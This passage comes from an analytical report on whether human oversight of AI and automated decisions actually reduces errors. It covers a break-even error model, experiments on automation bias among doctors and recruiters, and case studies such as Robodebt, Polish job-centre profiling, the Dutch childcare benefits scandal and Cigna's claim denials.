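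The second flaw follows from the first. If lawmakers assume that oversight works, they will approve tools they would otherwise reject. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, because they could overrule it. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and if the score does change sentences, the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough.

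Green would have an agency justify in writing that a tool is trustworthy and suits the decision, rather than remove people and let the tool run alone. If people are to oversee the tool, the agency would also need experimental evidence that they can. Developers would test this oversight first on members of the public and then on the officials who will use the tool. The agency should presume that the oversight doesn't work until the results show that it improves decisions. The public or an elected body would then review the evidence and approve or reject the tool, and the agency would keep monitoring it afterwards.

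Green wrote about governments, but the same burden of proof in the Tempe tests would have required Uber to show, in a simulator or on a closed track, that a lone operator several hours into a shift still notices a pedestrian in time.

Even perfect oversight would not satisfy Green in every case. Critics of police facial recognition object to the surveillance itself, and a reviewer who caught every false match would only make that surveillance easier for the police to defend.

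### Blame without control

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology at the operator's expense. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators worsened a partial meltdown by shutting off pumps, and early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that started the accident.

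In Tempe, the police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator might face charges. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own safety features while its software was driving, and these would probably have stopped the car in time. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. This is only partly a case of blame without control, because she did something wrong by watching a video. But she had no say over the brakes, the software or the size of the crew, and the people who decided those things were not prosecuted.

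Operators don't always take the blame. When software errors in the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and by the time the public heard of it, inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. Boeing at first blamed the pilots for two 737 Max crashes that killed 346 people, as Crootof and colleagues recount, but investigators then found a design flaw and learned that Boeing had misled the regulator. Good investigations can correct the initial account, though often too late to spare the operator from blame.

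A powerless person in the loop may not even feel responsible. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about a drone crash, and less causally connected to it, than those who had one. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) concludes that the law should recognise which arrangements can work and assign responsibility accordingly, without scapegoating the human.

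### What the replies to Green establish

Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence on oversight is mixed but don't think it justifies dismissing oversight in general. Operators have caught machine errors in some settings, and better design can help them. For example, a system can propose a set of possible answers and pass the case to a person only when the set contains more than one. People who chose from such a set were more accurate on some tasks. Green also sees promise in better design, such as making reviewers form a view before they see the machine's, so much of the disagreement is about who must prove what, and when. Green's answer can also harm people, because officials keep deciding without the tool while an agency runs its experiments, and does so if they decide worse than the tool would.

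A different reply is that human review has value beyond catching errors. Some defenders believe that a machine's decision on an important matter reduces a person to data, so a human decision is more respectful whatever its quality. Green's evidence can't refute this view, but the view implies that a recruiter who rejects an applicant in ten seconds without opening the CV has shown respect, which is hard to believe. A weaker and more plausible version is that the human matters because they can listen to someone's circumstances, explain the outcome and let the person contest it. An agency can check whether its reviewers do these things.

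Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved. They add that a human might make a decision seem more legitimate even when the reasons given are inaccurate, which supports Green's concern as much as it answers it.

Accountability is a good reason for human review only if the reviewer has the power, information, judgement and time to decide. Otherwise the reviewer takes the blame for errors they couldn't prevent, which Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The replies therefore give reasons to keep a person involved even where review doesn't reduce errors, but they don't justify an agency's claim that it does.

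### When review reduces errors

Whether review reduces errors depends on three numbers:

- *e* is the share of the AI system's outputs that are wrong.
- *c* is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects.
- *f* is the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns.

Review reduces the number of errors only if the rate at which it removes errors, *e* × *c*, is greater than the rate at which it adds them, (1 − *e*) × *f*. The table applies this to 1,000 cases and an imaginary reviewer who corrects 40% of wrong outputs and overturns 3% of right ones. In the last column, a missed error counts three times as much as a wrong override.

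| AI outputs that are wrong (*e*) | Errors fixed | Errors added | Total errors, before and after review | Weighted benefit against harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 27 | 100, then 87 | 120 against 27 |
| 5% | 20 | 28.5 | 50, then 58.5 | 60 against 28.5 |
| 2% | 8 | 29.4 | 20, then 41.4 | 24 against 29.4 |

When the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, review corrects more errors than it adds. If a better model halves the error rate to 5%, the same review adds more errors than it corrects, because the reviewer has fewer wrong answers to find and more right answers to spoil. The break-even error rate is *e* = *f* / (*c* + *f*), or about 7% for this reviewer.

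If a missed error is three times as bad as a wrong override, review is worthwhile again at 5%, and the break-even point falls to about 2.4%. This weight depends on context. Overlooking a broken hip does far more damage than ordering an unnecessary second scan, whereas in a photo-sorting app the two kinds of mistake matter about equally. Engineers can measure the three shares, but deciding how many unnecessary scans are as bad as one missed fracture is a value judgement. Even with a high weight, review doesn't help if the reviewer corrects nothing. For example, missing a pedestrian is vastly worse than braking for no reason, but *c* is close to zero if the operator is watching a video.

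Technical progress changes the error rate, and therefore how much control is sufficient. It can also make reviewers more accurate. If a better screen raised *c* to 60% and cut *f* to 2%, the unweighted break-even point would fall from 7% to 3.2%. The case for checking every output therefore weakens as models improve but strengthens as review tools do. A law that permanently requires a person to approve each output could start to cause errors, but an agency that drops review because its model has improved may be overlooking a better way to review.

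An agency would have to measure these numbers, as Green proposes, and a small test may not be enough. In the X-ray example, doctors corrected 8 of 20 planted errors, or 40%. With so few errors, their true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 64%. If the software is wrong in 10% of cases and *f* is 3%, review reduces errors only when *c* is above 27%, so the test couldn't show whether it does. Telling the doctors to be more suspicious might not help, because *c* and *f* tend to rise together. If *c* rose to 60% and *f* to 8%, they would fix 60 errors in 1,000 cases but introduce 72 new ones.

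Reviewing fewer cases may be better. Suppose the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, and a person reviews only contested decisions. If 30 of the 50 people with wrong decisions contest them, along with 70 of the other 950, the reviewer fixes 12 errors and adds about 2. That leaves about 40 errors, compared with 58.5 if the same reviewer checks every decision. But the other 20 wrong decisions are never reviewed, and Green points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review.

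### What the calculation leaves out

The model treats all missed errors as equally serious, so it doesn't account for rare disasters. At a 5% error rate, reviewing 100,000 cases adds a net 850 errors. If one of those cases would end in a disaster and the reviewer has a 40% chance of preventing it, review is still worthwhile when the disaster is worse than about 2,100 ordinary errors, as a death on the road might well be.

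It also assumes that *c* stays the same as the AI improves, which is optimistic when people and machines find the same cases difficult. Suppose half of the AI's 100 errors are obvious and the reviewer catches 80% of them, while the other half are subtle and the reviewer catches none. The average is 40%, as in the table. If the next model eliminates the obvious errors, the reviewer fixes nothing and still adds 28.5 errors, so review makes the results worse however heavily missed errors are weighted. Errors can also be correlated, as when one software fault affects hundreds of cases. A person who notices the pattern and can stop the system is then more useful than the case-by-case calculation suggests.

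Finally, the model does not include any value that a human decision has in itself. It can only be used to calculate how many extra errors human review causes, which at a 5% error rate is 8.5 per 1,000 cases. Some people would accept those errors for the chance to have a person decide, but the harm falls on those whose correct outcomes the reviewer overturns.

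## Experiments on people who review AI outputs

Human review of an AI system's outputs reduces errors only if reviewers fix more errors than they introduce. Researchers measure both by giving people a set of outputs, some of them wrong, and comparing their final answers with the correct ones. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where a reviewer follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, where a reviewer misses a problem that the system didn't flag. Most recent experiments measure errors of commission, and many use doctors as reviewers because medicine has plenty of cases with known answers.

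### Doctors who see an AI's answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw an AI system's answer with the sources it had retrieved, judged whether those sources supported the answer, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

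This is a good result for AI as an assistant, but a worse one for doctors as overseers of AI. The published counts also imply how often the AI itself was right:

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| AI's answer wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The AI was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so using its answers without review would have produced 92 errors, compared with the physicians' 128. The physicians avoided about a third of the AI's errors but got about a tenth of the decisions wrong that the AI had got right. Because the AI was right seven times as often as it was wrong, the physicians added more errors than they avoided.

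The same physicians might help more on harder questions. A version of the system built on the same family of models correctly answered only 62.2% of open-ended questions from newer case reports. If physicians treated those answers as they treated the ones in the experiment, they would remove about twice as many errors as they added. However, they might review answers to open-ended questions differently from multiple-choice answers.

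When the AI was wrong and the physician's first answer was right, physicians who saw no support for the AI in the sources kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported the AI kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These groups are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign physicians to them at random. The difference may arise because questions are harder when a wrong answer looks well supported.

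Results from experiments with medical images vary more. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, where the important threshold was 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold. They corrected a wrong estimate in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right one in 38, so on this measure the advice caused slightly more errors than it fixed. In a 2025 radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, and by 9.6 points among students.

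Experience seems to protect reviewers from being misled by AI errors, though how much is uncertain. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, also from 2025, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, the least experienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. The most experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both with and without AI.

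An older, much-cited experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions could mislead even very experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

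Those falls overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because they are measured against readings with correct suggestions rather than unaided readings. If a very experienced radiologist would have scored 70% without a suggestion, a wrong one would have lowered the score by about 25 points rather than 37. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital would accept from a real product.

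### Professionals who choose applicants

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. Professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well at the sums or repaid more of the loan.

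About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also biased choices against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

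Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The AI's weak influence still changed which group was disadvantaged. These reviewers often overrode the AI and the discrimination remained, which is a further reason not to treat a high override rate as proof of good oversight.

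The experiment simplified hiring a great deal. The work consisted of five minutes of sums, and the professionals saw six characteristics and no CV. They also got no feedback on whether their choices were good, although following either AI would have earned most of them more money. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

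A University of Washington experiment found much greater deference to AI. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. Four of the five candidates were equally qualified, with names and affiliations that signalled their race. Participants chose candidates from the group the AI favoured up to 90% of the time. The title of Norton (2026), *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, presents that maximum as the rate for recruiters, but the participants were members of the public.

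Equal qualifications probably explain much of the difference between the two results. When four candidates are equally good, following the AI doesn't mean choosing a worse candidate, and a reviewer could defend each choice. The discrimination appears only across many choices, so a manager who looks at monthly shortlisting rates could see it, but a recruiter who checks applications one by one would struggle to.

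### People and AI together, compared with either alone

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known summary of this research, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, so it predates the newest models. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. This shortfall was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. It occurred mainly in decision tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. Combinations also tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better.

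If that last pattern holds, better AI will make human review a net loss in more and more tasks. Trials with language models have so far given little reason to doubt the pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several of them. Goh and colleagues (2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but they took longer and did not clearly beat the model alone. Everett and colleagues (2026) found that doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but did not show that they outperformed the AI alone.

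These trials compare average scores, and few are large enough to show whether doctors prevent rare fatal mistakes. A hospital might reasonably accept a slightly lower average if doctors prevented those mistakes.

Microsoft's study in *Science* on 22 October 2026, announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), found an even larger gap between AI and doctors. Its system, MAI-DxO, asks questions about a simulated patient, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

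No physician in this comparison reviewed the AI's diagnoses, so the study can't show how many of the AI's errors a doctor would catch or how many of its correct diagnoses a doctor would reject. It does cast doubt on having a general physician diagnose each hard case alone and overrule the AI whenever the two disagree, because accuracy would fall from 83% to 36%.

But checking a diagnosis can be easier than finding one. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease might still notice that the AI's suggestion doesn't fit a blood test. A useful experiment would show doctors the AI's diagnosis and reasoning in all 304 hard cases, including the 52 or so it got wrong. The cases were also unusually confusing, and the physicians were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would probably call in a specialist. Microsoft's planned study with a Boston hospital will compare the system's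 assessments with physicians' independent ones, so it may not test how well doctors review the AI's output either.

### The Swedish breast screening trial

The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a trial with real patients. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a system in which AI sent each examination to one or two radiologists, depending on risk, and helped them detect cancers. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups, 19 of whom were excluded from the analysis.

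The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds and include some that screening missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 cancers. This result met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported screening was no worse, but it did not establish that AI lowered the rate.

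Screening with AI found 81% of cancers, compared with 74% without it. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. Radiologists had 44% fewer readings with AI, according to an earlier analysis cited in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

MASAI tested radiologists and AI working together and did not measure how the radiologists responded to wrong suggestions. They may have shown as much automation bias as those in the Dratsch experiment, but the gains from a good AI outweighed it, or they may have been more careful because the patients were real. Either way, the trial supports matching the amount of human review to the risk of each case, as the AI Act's word "commensurate" suggests.

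The retailer with 2,000 applicants could try something similar by sending doubtful rejections to two recruiters and clear ones to just one. But it would struggle to tell whether this worked, because an employer almost never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, whereas a missed cancer usually becomes apparent within a few years.

### Do the usual remedies work?

Oversight rules assume that certain measures, most commonly training, will make reviewers better. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions with serious errors planted by the researchers. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. According to Patel, who writes a health newsletter, the first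 group scored 84.9% and the second 14 points less. The second group was also 18.3 points worse at naming the correct diagnosis first.

The trial shows that a serious problem remains after 20 hours of training, which matters because many reviewers will get much less. It doesn't establish Patel's conclusion that the problem isn't one of education, because every participant had the training, and untrained physicians might have lost 25 points instead of 14. The trial also had no group without AI, so part of the 14-point loss may reflect the lack of good advice rather than the influence of bad advice.

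Explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, as *Trusting the Tool* reports, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. If a hiring tool rejects someone for lacking a forklift licence, a recruiter can check that in seconds, but a reason like "weak leadership potential" is hard to check and mainly makes the score sound better founded. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses shown, even though they contained significant errors.

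Explanations may do better at revealing bias. Walter (2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more participants notice the bias. But noticing bias doesn't guarantee that people will act on it. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see on screen that the generic AI marked applicants down for being women, and the AI still influenced their choices.

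That experiment is also evidence against relying on warnings. The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. For chest X-rays, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites evidence that clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even when told that the system was unreliable. A reviewer can't tell from a general warning which output to doubt. In the University of Washington experiment, however, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal their own unconscious associations, though much of the bias remained.

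Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer has better support. *Trusting the Tool* reports that it reduces over-reliance. This is plausible, since a reviewer who has already reached an answer can compare it with the AI's. But the dermatologists in the 2026 experiment all answered first, and they still abandoned 17 of 48 right answers when the AI was wrong. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show how many more they would have abandoned in that case. In the Everett trial, doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

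This remedy also takes a lot of time, because the retailer's recruiters would have to read all 2,000 applications before seeing any scores. A company could reserve it for borderline cases or a random sample.

Little evidence supports using a second human reviewer, which the AI Act relies on for biometric matches. In MASAI, the nearest large experiment, AI sent many examinations to a single radiologist, and screening did no worse. In the Dratsch results, very experienced radiologists were wrong in about 55% of cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. If two such readers made independent errors, both would be wrong in roughly 30% of those cases, but their errors probably wouldn't be independent because both would see the same wrong suggestion. Hiding the suggestion from the second reader should make the check more independent, but it would also deprive that reader of good suggestions.

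### What laboratory tasks leave out

Experiments usually give people more time than they have at work. Participants in the Goh trial had 60 minutes for up to six cases, according to ConsultantLive's *Using Language Models as Diagnosis Aid Doesn't Improve Physician Accuracy*. That is about ten minutes per case, while the recruiter who clicks through 2,000 outcomes has ten seconds for each. *Stuck on Suggestions* tested time pressure directly. The experts abandoned right answers for wrong advice about 7% of the time whether or not they had to hurry, but their estimates were less accurate when they did. These figures are descriptive, because the researchers had too little usable data for their planned statistical tests.

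Boredom is harder to reproduce in an experiment because participants expect something to happen, while an operator may watch a system work correctly for weeks. Before the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, which The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* says was long enough for the operator to become complacent. An hour-long experiment can't show what happens at the end of a 40-hour working week.

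Errors are also much more common in experiments than in most products on the market. If X-ray software is wrong on one image in 200, a doctor who reads 50 images a day will see an error about every four days. The radiologists in the Dratsch experiment saw 12 errors in 40 images. Even without AI, people often miss what they don't expect. In an older experiment described in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had put an image of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it. Rare errors may therefore be harder to catch than the experiments suggest, although there are also fewer of them to cause harm.

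A short experiment can't reveal whether reviewers lose skill over time. The best-known evidence comes from an observational study of colonoscopy in Poland, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four centres introduced AI that helps doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop. If the loss of skill is real, it weakens oversight most when the AI fails and a doctor has to take over.

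Participants' incentives could make automation bias look stronger or weaker than it is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who often want to finish quickly, on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The other four studies all tested experts on tasks similar to their own work. This suggests that some experiments exaggerate the problem, but several of the newer medical experiments also used experts and realistic tasks and still found automation bias.

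People who review AI outputs at work face pressures that are absent in a laboratory. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals said they represented their employer's perspective and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. A recruiter whose employer praises speed and questions every override has a career reason to accept the AI's score. A hospital doctor who fears a lawsuit may instead order a second scan whenever the AI raises an alarm. Few experiments vary these pressures, so their size is unknown.

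### Where the results conflict with the law's expectations

The results of these experiments conflict with the assumption behind Article 14 of the AI Act, that overseers who have the abilities it expects will use them in the right cases. They don't show that people lack these abilities. The physicians with 20 hours of training were free to ignore ChatGPT, and the human resources professionals ignored their AI about half the time.

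*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports a simulation in which trainee doctors classified breast images and then recommended what to do next, sometimes with a wrong risk estimate from an AI. Among cases they had classified correctly, they changed the recommendation to follow the AI 19.4% of the time. They made the reverse mistake, a wrong classification with the right recommendation, in 4.3% of evaluations. An auditor who checked only whether the trainees could interpret the images would have missed the harm. The participants were trainees in a simulation, so specialists' recommendations may depart from their classifications less often.

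The UK regulator's draft guidance is more demanding than Article 14 in one respect, because its criteria include whether reviewers actually considered the relevant factors in each case, but this does not measure their accuracy. The dermatologists would probably count as meaningfully involved, since they studied each question, examined the sources and used their own judgement, but only a test could reveal that they made more errors than the AI. The Parliament Magazine article called for compulsory tests of human oversight while the AI Act was still a proposal, but Article 14 does not expressly require them.

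Such tests are difficult where the risk is to fundamental rights. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that automation bias is a departure from the outcome an unbiased reviewer would have reached, so a tester has to know that outcome. A later scan can show whether a hip was broken, but in hiring, the software firm, the retailer and the recruiter may each define fairness differently, and the Act doesn't clearly settle whose definition the recruiter should apply. The retailer can test its recruiters by planting 20 wrong scores, but it has to decide what counts as unfair before it can plant unfair ones.

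## Evidence from systems in use

Experiments leave out deadlines, supervisors and the months in which nothing seems to go wrong. Auditors, courts and journalists have examined several working systems that officials or employees were supposed to oversee. Some were simple rule-based programs, not AI, but the people reviewing their output faced much the same difficulties.

When a reviewer misses a mistake, the reviewer has failed if a careful, well-trained replacement with the same screen, amount of time and boss would have caught it. Otherwise, the arrangement has failed, and more training would have achieved little.

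### Polish clerks who rarely disagreed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk interviewed each person and picked answers from fixed lists. Software then turned 24 pieces of data into a score and proposed a profile. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. Those in the third, about 30% of the unemployed, could get very little in practice.

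The clerk had the final say over the profile. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that clerks overrode the software in just under 1% of cases, and higher estimates stay below 4%. Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. Agreeing with the software was also less work, because clerks had to justify a profile only if they disagreed.

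The low rate doesn't mean clerks trusted the system. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted it changed. The rate also misses some human influence, because some clerks chose answers that would produce the profile they wanted. In those cases, the software would have recorded agreement even though the clerk had in effect decided the profile.

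Clerks could see the person and the proposed profile, but not the scoring formula, which the ministry kept secret until a digital rights group won access in court. The ministry had tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others, partly for budget reasons. Clerks could move individuals to a different profile but could not change those targets.

AlgorithmWatch reports that Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the jobseeker profiling system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile. Even a careful official who saw one jobseeker at a time would probably have missed that pattern, so the failure was mainly in how the process was set up.

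Jobseekers in Poland had little power to correct their profiles. The country's Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny) struck down the legal basis for profiling because parliament had left rules on personal data to a minister (*Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16*, 2018). But it held that the constitution did not require a separate appeal against a profile. The minister had argued that people could ask for a new profile, though the same formula would presumably have produced that one too.

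### Robodebt, which removed the reviewer

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures, so the software spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly declared no income while on benefits. Averaging would make it look as if they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and lied about it.

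Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for details. By late 2016, the government was sending more than 20,000 automated notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Checking them all the old way would have required roughly 50 times as many reviews. Instead, recipients had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier.

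Senior officials could have stopped the Robodebt scheme. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that income averaging was not consistent with the law. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal later set aside individual debts, but the tribunal did not publish these decisions and the department did not appeal them, so each ruling helped only one person. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) lists the lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner among the checks that did not or could not end the scheme.

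Australia's Robodebt scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the rules for calculating income, according to an overview of the inquiry published by the country's financial regulator, APRA (2024). In 2020, the government reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on income averaging. Most individual debts went unreviewed because the scheme assigned no one to review them. But some senior officials knew of the legal problem and had the authority to act, so more conscientious people in their positions could have done better.

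### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefits, and officials manually checked those with the highest scores. In its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty International found that these officials received no information on why an application had scored high. They could ask parents for documents, but they could not tell whether the score reflected a sign of fraud or simply a foreign nationality, which was one of the model's risk factors. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

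Even an official who understood the score had to apply a harsh rule. Suppose a parent received €10,000 in benefits but couldn't prove having paid €200 of the family's own share of the costs. Under the tax administration's "all or nothing" reading of the law, the parent had to repay the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the administration, parliament and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

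Internal warnings did not lead to a quick correction. In 2017, a lawyer at the benefits office advised in a memo that the office had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice. She did what people expect of an overseer but lacked the power to change the outcome.

Better human review of the risk scores would have spared some families an investigation, but it would not have changed the repayment rule, which ruined many of the families that officials did investigate. When an inquiry blames "the algorithm" or "the human in the loop", it is worth checking whether the harm would still have occurred with a perfectly accurate score and a perfectly attentive official.

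### Health insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

Review times in business rarely become public, but in March 2023 ProPublica reported those of Cigna, a large American health insurer. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees. A program called PxDx checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for the diagnosis. If the claim didn't match the list, the program passed it to a company doctor to reject. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

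That adds up to about 100 hours of work, compared with 15,000 hours at three minutes per claim. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors could submit 50 denials at a time in about ten seconds, without opening the patients' files.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx is a simple tool that checks codes on common, low-cost procedures, speeds up payments to doctors, and doesn't use AI. It also said the check takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it.

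The reply is partly persuasive, because a clerk or a program can reject a claim with the wrong code in a second, much as a recruiter can reject an applicant who lacks a required licence. But then the doctor's signature serves little purpose, except that many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. A patient who has already had the treatment may still have to pay for it.

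Both the doctors and the arrangement they worked under failed at Cigna. The doctors had the training and authority to open a file, but the company had built a screen that let them sign denials in bulk. Opening a file was less useful in the Polish clerks' situation and impossible under Robodebt. The review time alone doesn't show how many of Cigna's denials were wrong. Successful appeals wouldn't show it either, because people who appeal are not typical of everyone whose claim was denied.

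### Programmers who review AI-written code

In these examples, organisations had too few reviewers for the volume of cases they had chosen to handle. Software companies now face the same shortage because AI writes code faster than their staff can read it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to double their output with AI within a year. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts them. Output per active developer reached about twice its earlier level in the tenth month. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

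| Share of changes that received... | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the increase in changes that had no human reviewer, because the total also grew. For every 100 changes the company made before, it made 310 at the end, and the number without a human reviewer rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. Reviewers commented on more changes in total than before, so the increase came from the greater volume of changes rather than from reviewers doing less.

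Yet the share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. This may mean that the lost human reviews had not been catching many serious faults, or that the AI reviewers caught them just as well. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature, which supports this reading.

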